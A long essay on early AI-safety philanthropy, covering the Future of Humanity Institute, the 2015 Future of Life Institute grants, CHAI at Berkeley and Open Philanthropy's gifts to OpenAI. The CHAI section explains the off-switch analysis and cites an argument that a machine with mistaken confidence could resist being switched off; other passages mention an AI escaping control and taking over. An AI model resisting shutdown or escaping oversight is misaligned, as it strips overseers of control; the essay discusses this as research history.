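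There is good evidence that FHI gave Bostrom help with *Superintelligence* that a philosopher working alone would not have had. A study group at the institute discussed the work in progress, and FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. FHI also hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, while Bostrom was writing the book.

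Bostrom would very likely have written something about AI even without the gifts. He had been thinking about the subject for years, and in 2003 he described a machine that, told to make paperclips, turns the planet into paperclip factories. But *Superintelligence* took about five years, and if he had also had to teach, he might have needed several more or settled for a few papers. A delay would have mattered, because the book came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and two years before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority.

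The 2018 forum history considered how FHI would have looked to a donor deciding whether to fund it between 2000 and 2010. That donor would naturally have examined the research FHI planned for the next few years. The author thought this would have missed the most valuable thing FHI was building, Bostrom's public standing. By the author's count, Bostrom had spent fourteen years writing more than a hundred papers and speaking at many hundreds of events before the book appeared. Few of those papers had much effect individually, but together they made him someone whose warning about AI a wide audience would take seriously.

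The figures available at the time would have misled a donor. FHI produced 40 journal papers in roughly its first twenty months, and Sandberg concedes that staff may have written a fair number of them to satisfy grants. By 2011 its most cited article was about enhancing human cognition, according to Timelines Wiki. Anyone who counted papers or citations would have concluded, roughly correctly, that FHI was a productive centre on the ethics of enhancement.

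The author has little direct evidence that standing matters, having only looked through a list of bestselling non-fiction and found few writers who were not already well known. MIRI's experience is better evidence, since AI researchers took much the same warning far more seriously from Bostrom, an Oxford professor, than from MIRI. But the comparison is imperfect, because Bostrom's book was also more careful and systematic than anything MIRI had published.

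Turning this into a rule for donors would be risky. Many academics spend fourteen years building a reputation without ever writing an influential book. Other employers also paid for the first five of Bostrom's fourteen years, before FHI existed. A donor in 2008 could have seen that he was clever and prolific, but could hardly have predicted a bestseller about AI that he had not yet started.

### What the book's readers did

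Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised *Superintelligence*, and Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. Sandberg reports that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success.

Musk's praise for Bostrom's book is weak evidence that it changed what he did. He had already invested in DeepMind, so he was thinking about advanced AI before he read it. He might have paid for safety research anyway, although the book may well have made him do it sooner.

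The evidence is strongest for Karnofsky, who gave much weight to the book's reception and to Stuart Russell's agreement when he explained why he had changed his mind. FHI may also have influenced Russell, who gave the main speech at a conference it hosted in Oxford in September 2013, a year before the book came out. If Martin's £1.3 million led Open Philanthropy to fund AI safety even a year earlier, and Open Philanthropy's grants did good, the money was very well spent.

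But deep learning, which also swayed Karnofsky, would have kept improving without Bostrom, and by the late 2010s it was making the subject hard to ignore. Ough thinks that without FHI, people would still have worked out how to govern AI, but they would have recognized the dangers later and had fewer experts. This seems right, though he doesn't estimate the delay, and nobody else seems to have done so.

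Ough also considers whether *Superintelligence* did harm. Altman helped found OpenAI the year after the book appeared, and he and others like him might have been less excited by the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. When Ough asked what FHI had achieved, Bostrom compared it to the French Revolution and said it was too early to tell. He thinks FHI helped humanity reflect on such questions sooner, but he does not claim to know how all the reactions to the book will balance out.

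Other critics doubt the quality of the ideas. Seth Baum, who works at a small organisation that researches catastrophic risks, told Ough that Bostrom's picture of a single AI that breaks out and takes over the world now looks dated, since the field seems to be heading towards many AI systems rather than one. He thought it harsh to call this a mistake, because Bostrom was writing before much relevant AI existed and the technology might still change direction. He also credited FHI with doing serious research to back up its fame.

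Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, thinks much of its work was poor and may even have made global risks harder to understand. She believes FHI was wrong to treat AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers when the same institutions and incentives produce many of them. FHI's usual answer is that these shared causes are worth studying, but that a small institute could not expect quick results from trying to change them. If Cremer is right, the book may have done some harm by drawing donors' money towards one narrow account of the problem.

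### Organisations that came out of FHI

Defenders of the gifts to FHI also point to the organisations its staff founded. The most influential may be Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Toby Ord, a researcher at FHI, set it up in 2009 with Will MacAskill, then a graduate student. The effective altruism movement grew largely out of it and later supplied much of the money for AI safety.

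FHI's part in this is doubtful. By Ough's account, Ord got the idea from the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also spend the price of the coat to save a distant child. According to the 2018 history, Ord and Bostrom were publishing together by 2006, but no other FHI researcher was on the list of early pledges. FHI paid Ord's salary and gave him sympathetic colleagues, but he would probably have started something similar in any job that left him time.

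Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates from 2012. Its first executive director was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, whom Sandberg describes as instrumental in establishing it. FHI was the only place to learn how to run this kind of institute, so without him Cambridge would have struggled to find someone equally experienced. Cambridge would probably still have opened the centre eventually.

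FHI can claim the most credit for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how governments and companies should manage the technology. Allan Dafoe came to FHI in 2017 to start it as a research programme. It became FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. Open Philanthropy was already FHI's main funder while the programme was growing, so the later donors deserve more of the credit than Martin. Dafoe might also have been able to base the programme elsewhere, since by then Open Philanthropy was paying for this kind of work at several institutions.

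The case for FHI's role in technical research is weaker. Ough notes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at FHI before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI on people's judgments of its answers that became standard in the industry. His version for Asterisk mentions only Leike. The researchers developed the method after leaving FHI, with colleagues from elsewhere, so crediting it to gifts to FHI would be generous. Owain Evans's widely used test of whether language models tell the truth is a better example, because he built it with two of FHI's research scholars.

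### Why FHI closed

Sandberg thinks FHI succeeded mainly because it worked on neglected subjects before they were fashionable and kept working on them for a long time. He also values its mixture of disciplines and its administrators, who often joined in the research. He concludes that long and loosely restricted funding is worth more to an institute than a large amount. FHI's history supports him, since the institute did its most influential work on small budgets and could not spend its largest grant. His opinion alone would be weak evidence, because grantees nearly always prefer money without conditions.

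He admits that FHI did too little to maintain good relations with the philosophy faculty, sometimes communicated very badly with other parts of the university, and kept its informal habits for too long as it grew to around forty people. But he blames the faculty for FHI's closure, which he describes as gradual suffocation. FHI's staff once counted 308 emails before they could spend a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, and in late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

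The university has said little in its own defence. It told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and in a public statement it said only that it regularly reviews how best to organise research. The faculty's chairman, whose arrival in 2018 some staff blamed for the trouble, declined to speak to Ough.

Some former insiders partly side with the faculty. Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that FHI constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative, even during his time there. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter in which he praised Bostrom's thinking but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of the relationship with Oxford. The recorded offences were mostly petty. For example, Asterisk reports that FHI bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill.

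The faculty valued articles in respected philosophy journals, while FHI wanted ideas that might improve the world, wherever they were published. By the time it closed, FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, and few of its staff were philosophers. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in the same faculty but in a more conventional academic style, outlasted FHI. This suggests that the faculty could tolerate the subject and that FHI's way of working was a large part of the problem.

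### What became of the money and the people

The closure matters most for Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant of 2018, then the largest in the faculty's history. Sandberg reports that much of it remained unspent because the faculty limited hiring. One reader of his report guessed that FHI still had at least £10 million in 2020, but Sandberg gives no such figure, and there seems to be no public account of where the unspent money went. If Open Philanthropy got that money back or moved it to other projects, the main loss was time.

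The money FHI did spend helped pay for its busiest years. In 2018 it began a two-year programme for promising young researchers and a scholarship for Oxford doctoral students. In early 2020 a team working on biological threats warned colleagues about the coronavirus. Ord published *The Precipice* that year, a popular book on existential risk that Boris Johnson quoted at the United Nations in 2021. Some of this work began before the grant, so it is hard to say how much Open Philanthropy added.

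A few hundred thousand pounds had been enough to create FHI in 2005, but by the end of 2020 more money could do almost nothing for it. FHI researcher Jan Kulveit had run a forecasting project during the first wave of Covid-19 and wanted to expand it to predict later waves around the world. A donor offered to pay, but the university found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers. He dropped the expansion.

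Open Philanthropy could perhaps have foreseen this. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left for Cambridge well before 2018 and knew how bad relations were. In 2019 FHI's staff listed things that might destroy the institute, and many staff members suggested some form of trouble with the administration, including a hiring freeze. Open Philanthropy could reasonably have asked for an agreement with the faculty about hiring before giving so much. Later, at FHI's request, it asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more freedom, but staff told Ough that the request was badly received.

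Most of FHI's former staff have continued with related work. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, Eric Drexler still works on how to govern AI, and Sandberg joined a research institute in Stockholm. Ord has joined MacAskill at Forethought, an Oxford non-profit, independent of the university, that studies the transition to very powerful AI. Dozens of others work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

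This supports the view that the early donors were in effect paying for people. Sandberg estimated that FHI offered only about 30 per cent of those it hired an extension when their first contracts ended, so most of its effect on the field would have come through former staff even if it had survived. The short contracts also put off established academics who had secure jobs and families to support.

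The staff may still have been more valuable together than apart. Sandberg told Ough that breakthroughs tend to come when clever people meet every day and have the means to try things. Cotton-Barratt, despite his complaints, thought the world had lost somewhere special. The closure also ended the training programmes, which had been bringing new people into the field. Nobody appears to have compared what the former staff now produce with what they did at FHI, and a comparison would be difficult because the field has changed so much.

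FHI said in its farewell message, quoted in BioEdge's *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, that leading AI companies and government agencies now study subjects that once barely survived on the margins of a philosophy department. A closing institute has an obvious motive for saying that it has finished its job, and Sandberg himself believes it could have achieved far more. But if the message is right, Oxford's name was most valuable to these subjects between 2005 and 2014, when hardly anyone else would take them seriously. Early donors funded the institute in those years, so its closure hardly changes how valuable their gifts look, but it makes the 2018 grant look considerably worse.

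### The charge of eugenics

Some critics think FHI's success was harmful. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email to a mailing list in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Émile Torres, once a supporter of Bostrom's ideas and now a leading critic, had found the email and was about to publish it. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

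The email gave new force to an older complaint about longtermism, the view, partly inspired by Bostrom's work, that protecting and improving the distant future is the most important moral task of our time. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* called longtermism "eugenics on steroids". When FHI closed, the Guardian used the phrase in the headline of a long article on what it called the institute's toxic and contested legacy. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, repeated the phrase but also included Bostrom's complaint about pressure to conform.

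The Guardian's article also dwelt on Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency businessman and donor to effective altruism whose company collapsed in late 2022 after he defrauded its customers. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* recommended the article and suggested that his disgrace might have influenced Oxford. His disgrace and the email may have made the university less willing to rescue FHI, but neither can explain the hiring freeze, which began two years before the collapse.

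Effective altruists replied that the article strung together loosely related anecdotes and treated Bankman-Fried as representative of a movement whose founders include people like Ord, who gives away everything he earns above a modest allowance. Ough mocked a separate Guardian news report for calling Bostrom "Elon Musk-backed" in its headline because of a single donation. These complaints about emphasis are fair, but they do not address the critics' claims about the ideas.

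The critics have a point about FHI's origins. It began by studying human enhancement, and both Bostrom and Sandberg had belonged to a movement that hoped to transform the human body and mind. But asking whether people should be free to enhance themselves is very different from wanting to decide who may have children, and FHI had largely given up that research by the time it turned to AI. Readers of *Superintelligence* also don't have to be longtermists to take its warning seriously, since an AI that escaped human control could kill people alive today.

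## Grants to university researchers: the 2015 Future of Life Institute competition and the Berkeley center

FHI had brought AI safety research to Oxford, but it employed few computer scientists. In 2015 and 2016, donors tried to interest the academics who built and taught AI in the subject. Most of Elon Musk's money went to small grants for 37 projects, about $7 million in all. Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to open a single centre at Berkeley.

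### The Puerto Rico conference

The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and several others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, and volunteers ran it at first. In early January 2015 it brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet economists, lawyers and people who already worried about advanced AI. Many researchers from a programme at the Future of Humanity Institute attended, and Nick Bostrom spoke about the future of research on superintelligence safety.

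The *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (Future of Life Institute, 2016) credits the institute's own conference with an open letter, a research agenda and Musk's gift. The letter called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) set out the agenda. Musk promised $10 million, saying he did so because leading AI researchers had agreed that safety mattered.

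Musk might well have paid for safety research without the conference, since he was already interested in the subject and was an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER 2015). But the conference probably explains why he gave the money to FLI and why most of it was meant for technical research. FLI expected its next conference to cost at least $150,000. If the first cost about as much and was responsible for even a tenth of Musk's gift, it raised more than six times its cost.

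Open Philanthropy, which sent people to the conference, said it was impressed by FLI's contacts, values and ability to get things done. Holden Karnofsky later named the conference among the things that changed his mind about AI risk. The open letter also helped prompt a director at the US National Science Foundation to contact Stuart Russell, who argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. These accounts come from the organisers and from a funder already interested in the subject. The number of sceptical attendees who went on to work on safety would be better evidence.

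### How FLI distributed Musk's money

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives the fullest account of the competition. Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, followed the process closely because it was considering adding its own money.

Musk allowed FLI to spend $6 million on the first round, in equal parts over three years. If FLI funded a one-year project, it would have money left over in the second and third years that it could not use for anything else in the round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which made it easier to fund short projects. Howie Lempel, one of its programme officers, also helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year schedule.

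Nearly 300 teams applied. Expert reviewers chose finalists, and a panel made the final selection in June. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the reviewers. He argued for eleven proposals that would probably have dropped out after the first round. Ten of them went forward, and four won grants.

FLI named the 37 winners on 1 July 2015. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* puts the total at about $7 million, while its later archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Some winners may have received less than FLI first recommended. Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the grant money, though Fortune (2015) reported that the money was part of Musk's gift. FLI planned to spend Musk's remaining $4 million on the areas that proved most promising, and it held a second, smaller round in 2018.

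The largest award, $1.5 million or more than a fifth of the total, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy that Oxford and Cambridge would share. Other winners wanted to make AI systems explain their decisions, keep weapons under human control or study the effects of AI on the economy. MIRI won a grant for its mathematical research. Another $69,000 went towards a one-day meeting in Washington on the future of work.

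Most of the grants were very small, averaging around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought would not even pay for one graduate student. FLI had told finalists that asking for less than $100,000 would improve their chances. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the proposals took too much work for the money on offer, and some strong teams from leading universities did withdraw, though nobody recorded why. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented among the winners.

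In hindsight this was probably the competition's most serious weakness, because nearly all of today's leading systems use deep learning. The competition did fund some work on it. Fuxin Li, for example, won a grant to study when image-recognition networks fail and how a robot could detect those failures. But fewer and larger grants might have attracted more of the people who were about to transform the field.

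Open Philanthropy also found that FLI, which had a reason to praise the applications because it wanted Open Philanthropy's money, had described them too favourably. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition from FHI, was also a friend and former colleague of one of the people deciding on Open Philanthropy's contribution.

### The verdict after eighteen months

Dewey soon moved to Open Philanthropy, where he helped assess the competition he had helped run, and FLI's staff read the assessment before it was published. Even so, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is more candid than most funders' accounts of their own grants.

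FLI had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy used these figures only as a rough sign of how many researchers had come across the subject. Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought another nine were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them, and that they probably would not have happened without the competition. He had not studied any of the projects in depth and had little confidence in the list.

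The other projects were less clearly results of Musk's gift. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism movement who would quite likely have done similar work anyway. Six went to projects on policy and strategy, some of which would probably also have gone ahead without the gift. Open Philanthropy doubted it would have chosen to fund any of the six.

Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that academics would relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. This is a common problem when a funder tries to create a field, since applicants look for overlap with what they already do. But even a superficial connection can be useful if it makes the subject respectable or leads a student to think about it. The assessment named hardly any projects, to protect the researchers' reputations, so outsiders cannot check which ones prompted the concern.

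Open Philanthropy claimed only a small part of the competition's general benefits, because the competition would have taken place without it. Its money had probably added about eight projects that would otherwise have just missed out. Six of these were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected, which suggests that the competition had not run out of good applicants. Lempel thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

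### Six grantees

Long Ouyang's project now looks like the most prescient, although it was among the cheaper ones. He received $99,750 to study how a computer could work out what people mean as well as what they literally say (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Long Ouyang*). *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want* (Davey 2017) explains that Ouyang showed people examples such as A, AAA and AAAAA and asked them to guess the rule. People notice that AA and AAAA are missing and conclude that the number of As must be odd. A program that takes the examples literally may infer only that every example contains an A. Ouyang wanted to build software that would take into account why someone had chosen those examples.

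Ouyang later joined OpenAI and was the first author of its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback to follow instructions. The paper addressed the same problem on a far larger scale, with a different method. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained with a very similar method. FLI may deserve some credit for encouraging Ouyang early, but he might have joined OpenAI anyway. People who think useful chatbots sped up a dangerous race would also hesitate to count this as a success.

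Paul Christiano proposed to study an AI that does what its human operator would have done if the operator had been involved in the decision. He later led safety research at OpenAI and helped develop learning from human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, as Campos and Schiff relate, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He is the most influential of the six, but his career is the weakest evidence of the grant's value. He was already working on the problem and advising Open Philanthropy, so he could surely have found the money elsewhere.

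In his 2015 proposal, Owain Evans wanted to teach computers to infer what people value even when those people procrastinate or plan badly. He now directs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. His page, *Owain Evans*, lists papers from 2025 on how training a language model to do one narrow bad thing can make it misbehave much more widely. His research topic has changed considerably, but he has stayed in the field, which matters if the competition's purpose was to develop researchers.

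Katja Grace's project, AI Impacts, received $49,310. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace 2015) reported that this and $8,700 from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. AI Impacts later became known for its large surveys of what AI researchers expect from the technology, which journalists and policymakers often quote. There is a good case that the grant made a difference, because such a small project might easily have stalled without the money.

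The last two projects are much harder to trace. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at a Swiss AI laboratory, received $196,650, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (2016). He thought mathematical proofs of safety depended on unrealistic assumptions, and wanted to raise an AI gradually instead. The AI would make many small changes to itself and keep those that experience supported, while researchers tested whether it still obeyed its constraints under pressure. He said in a Future of Life Institute article (2016) that the teaching and testing still needed much work.

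Steunebrink co-founded a company, NNAISENSE, and has published little since 2017, according to the bibliography *Bas R. Steunebrink*. For 2022 it lists a book, *The Road to General Intelligence*, and a related workshop paper, so he had not given up on the subject. But the leading AI companies have taken a different approach, and his method for controlling an AI's growth does not seem to have caught on.

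Alex Aiken, a computer scientist at Stanford, received $100,813 to prove that certain AI programs correctly carry out their underlying mathematics. The programs he named use the rules of probability to combine uncertain evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* describes the plan but lists no results, though he may have published related work elsewhere. AI has since developed in a different direction, and the programs he planned to verify play little part in today's large language models. Even a proof that the software calculates correctly would not show what a trained model has learned.

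Steunebrink's grant was larger than Ouyang's and Grace's combined. A donor in 2015 could hardly have known which would matter more, which is the usual reason for making many small grants. But three of these six recipients are among the best-known names on FLI's list, so this sample makes the competition look more successful than a random six would.

The influential paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how hard it is to say what the competition achieved. It described five practical problems, such as stopping a machine from causing damage as a side effect of its task, in terms that let ordinary machine-learning researchers work on them. Two of its six authors, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, were grantees, but the other four worked at Google or OpenAI, and Steinhardt's grant was for a summer programme. The paper may have benefited from contacts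 made through FLI, but crediting it to Musk's gift would be hard to justify.

### The founding of CHAI

Russell received about $340,000 through FLI's competition. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy offered him $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) gave the same figure when it announced the grant.

Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre at a major university would make safety a normal part of AI research. Students could learn about it there and perhaps build careers on it, and established researchers could spend more time on it. Funding new academic centres also seemed to be common when philanthropists had succeeded in creating a field. Finally, Open Philanthropy wanted to support Russell himself, who had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks. The funder knew of no equally senior mainstream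 academic who cared as much about the same risks.

It recorded few doubts. It gave a 50 per cent chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers. The forecast depended partly on fundraising, because the grant provided only $1.1 million a year. Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

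Open Philanthropy kept paying. The table shows four of its grants for the centre.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Five years | Opening CHAI |
| November 2019 | Berkeley | $200,000 | Two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| After January 2019 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $705,000 | Two years | Machine-learning researchers and other help for CHAI |
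| January 2021 | Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Five years | More research and student training |

The four grants in the table total about $18.4 million. Two of the dates come from notices by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna: *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is a non-profit that helps university groups with hiring and other practical work. Open Philanthropy had already supported its work with CHAI through grants in July 2017 and January 2019, which the table omits.

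The 2021 renewal was more than twice the size of the first grant, so Open Philanthropy was presumably satisfied. The reason it gave was that more money and a long commitment would let CHAI expand its research and training. It did not explain which of CHAI's earlier results had justified the increase.

### CHAI's ideas

Wikipedia's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* describes CHAI's main approach as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behavior. Russell had been developing this idea since the late 1990s. In June 2016, two months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant, he and three Berkeley colleagues posted a paper that extended it. In their version, the machine and the person work together towards the person's goal, which only the person knows.

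The same four researchers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, then asked whether such a machine would let someone switch it off. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of gaining the person 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing them 10. If the machine acts, the expected result is 2 points, and if it turns itself off, the result is zero. If it waits for a decision from a person who knows whether the action is good, that person will allow it only when it is. The expected result is then 6 points, so the machine serves the person best by leaving the switch alone.

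The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. In this example, if the person is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the expected result falls back to 2 points, and the machine would do better to ignore anyone less reliable. The advantage also disappears if the machine is already sure of what is good. Ryan Carey argued in a paper for MIRI that a machine with mistaken assumptions about people could wrongly become confident enough to resist being switched off.

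AI companies now train their systems on human preferences, but mainly through learning from human feedback, the method Christiano helped develop. In the standard version, a second model learns to predict which of two results people would prefer, and the main system is trained to produce results that the second model scores highly. Like CHAI's work, this method is based on the premise that people cannot write down everything they want. It leaves out CHAI's more distinctive idea, that a machine should remain uncertain about its goal and therefore defer to people. CHAI has probably influenced researchers' thinking about the problem more than companies' products.

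The center continues to publish. For instance, ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* lists *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, a 2025 paper by Russell, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and the CHAI researcher Michael Cohen. We would learn little about the grants by counting such papers, because Berkeley's AI researchers would have published plenty anyway.

### Students, reputation and what would have happened anyway

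The careers of CHAI's doctoral students are stronger evidence. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT. Rohin Shah leads safety research at Google DeepMind, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. Dragan, one of CHAI's founding professors, joined Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead its safety and alignment work.

Hadfield-Menell was already working with Russell when the centre opened, so he would probably have written much the same thesis without it. The grant may have made more difference to Shah, who was studying how to make computers write programs and moved to CHAI after it opened. He might have found another way into the field, but in 2017 few universities had a group he could have joined. A proper estimate of the grant's effect would need the same history for every student, including those who left the field.

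Russell's public role grew in the same years. He published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, in 2019, gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021 and testified to the US Senate in 2023. His argument that machines should be uncertain about human goals also appears in the 2020 edition of his textbook, which may reach more young researchers than anything else he has written on the subject.

CHAI deserves only part of the credit for this. Russell had been warning about AI before the centre existed, and the National Science Foundation came to him because of an open letter and his reputation. He also had about $2.1 million from FLI, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust. Most of it was already committed, though, and the Leverhulme money would arrive over ten years. He would surely have written and spoken about the risks without Open Philanthropy's money.

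The case for the grant rests more on the people around Russell. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. Russell had an obvious reason to say he needed the money, but his other grants could not have paid for a centre of the size he wanted. A famous professor can make a subject respectable by himself, but students need stipends, as well as supervisors and colleagues who will take their work seriously.

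There seems to be little independent assessment of whether CHAI was a good use of money. Most assessments come from Open Philanthropy or from people who have worked at the centre. Berkeley's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account of its founding grant before publication. The yearly review of alignment research on LessWrong gives an outside view of CHAI's papers, but it does not estimate what would have happened without CHAI.

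The first grant was probably more valuable per dollar. In 2016 it paid for a safety group at a leading computer science department, when such groups hardly existed. By 2021 students could find safety groups elsewhere, and companies had begun to pull ahead of universities. Campos and Schiff point out that only the largest companies can afford the computing power and salaries much of today's research requires. The second grant was still useful because it funded more doctoral places, and companies and non-profits needed people to hire, but it could not repeat the first grant's effect of making the subject respectable.

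## Gifts to OpenAI while it was a non-profit

Seven months after its first grant to CHAI, Open Philanthropy gave more than five times as much to OpenAI, a young non-profit that was trying to build advanced AI itself. The gifts to OpenAI are probably the most disputed of the period. They supported an organisation that employed many safety researchers, but its chatbot, ChatGPT, set off a commercial race at the end of 2022.

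### The pledge and the payments

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and the founders wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence and wanted a charity to own it. They announced that their backers had committed $1 billion, though they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

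Musk's payments are the best documented, because he later sued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers described them in a January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). He gave about $38 million, partly in quarterly instalments of $5 million and partly by paying the rent on OpenAI's offices. Just under $10 million came after he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said in 2024 that its other donors had given more than $90 million. This brings the total to roughly $130 million, about an eighth of the pledge.

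| Source | Date | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and other backers | December 2015 | $1 billion | Pledge |
| Musk | 2016–17 | About $25 million | Quarterly donations |
| Musk | 2016–20 | $12.7 million | Office rent |
| Open Philanthropy | From 2017 | $30 million over three years | General support, with a board seat |
| Microsoft | July 2019 | $1 billion | Investment in the new for-profit company |
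| Microsoft | March 2021 | $2 billion | Further investment |
| Microsoft | January 2023 | $10 billion | Further investment |

At first the gap between the pledge and the payments hardly mattered. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was around $32 million. At that rate $1 billion would have lasted about thirty years. But that year the founders came to believe they would need far more capital than donors could provide, and they began to discuss setting up a company.

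In the discussions, Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which would pay for the research. The other three seemed to prefer a for-profit affiliate of their own. In September 2017 Musk told them that he would stop giving unless they committed to keeping OpenAI a non-profit, since otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman and Brockman assured him that they wanted to keep the non-profit, but his quarterly donations still ended that year.

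### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in three yearly instalments of $10 million. Each instalment was nearly as much as AI Impacts forecast the whole AI safety field would spend in 2017, and that year's instalment covered almost a third of OpenAI's spending. The full $30 million was sixty times Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy (2017) thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but it made the grant mainly for the partnership that came with it. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. He expected to encourage alignment research and careful thinking about future policy problems, and to put OpenAI in touch with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

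Open Philanthropy's case for paying so much depended on transformative AI arriving within twenty years. It argued that the organisations that built the technology would then have far more influence over the outcome than those that only studied the risks. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two strongest candidates to build it. It also thought nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, so a close relationship with a leading laboratory was a better use of money than any particular research project.

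Open Philanthropy's forecast of OpenAI's importance has held up well, and much better than its forecasts about research agendas. Few people in 2017 would have guessed how important OpenAI would become. Open Philanthropy was less accurate about its relationship with OpenAI. It acknowledged that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought some discoveries might need to stay secret. But it described OpenAI's leaders as highly aligned with its own values and said it no longer knew of any clear disagreement with them.

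Karnofsky had close personal ties to OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked there, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in deciding that OpenAI was one of the two leading groups, so OpenAI employees may have helped to assess their own employer. That assessment turned out to be right, but the ties could have made Karnofsky too trusting of OpenAI's leadership, and disclosing them did not correct for that.

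### Who held the seat

Karnofsky served on the board from 2017 to 2021. He left because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic, a rival started by former OpenAI staff. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year. She was not an Open Philanthropy employee when she joined, and Karnofsky has said that the grant bought a seat only "for a few years". Many people nonetheless assume that she inherited Open Philanthropy's seat, and Karnofsky may well have recommended her.

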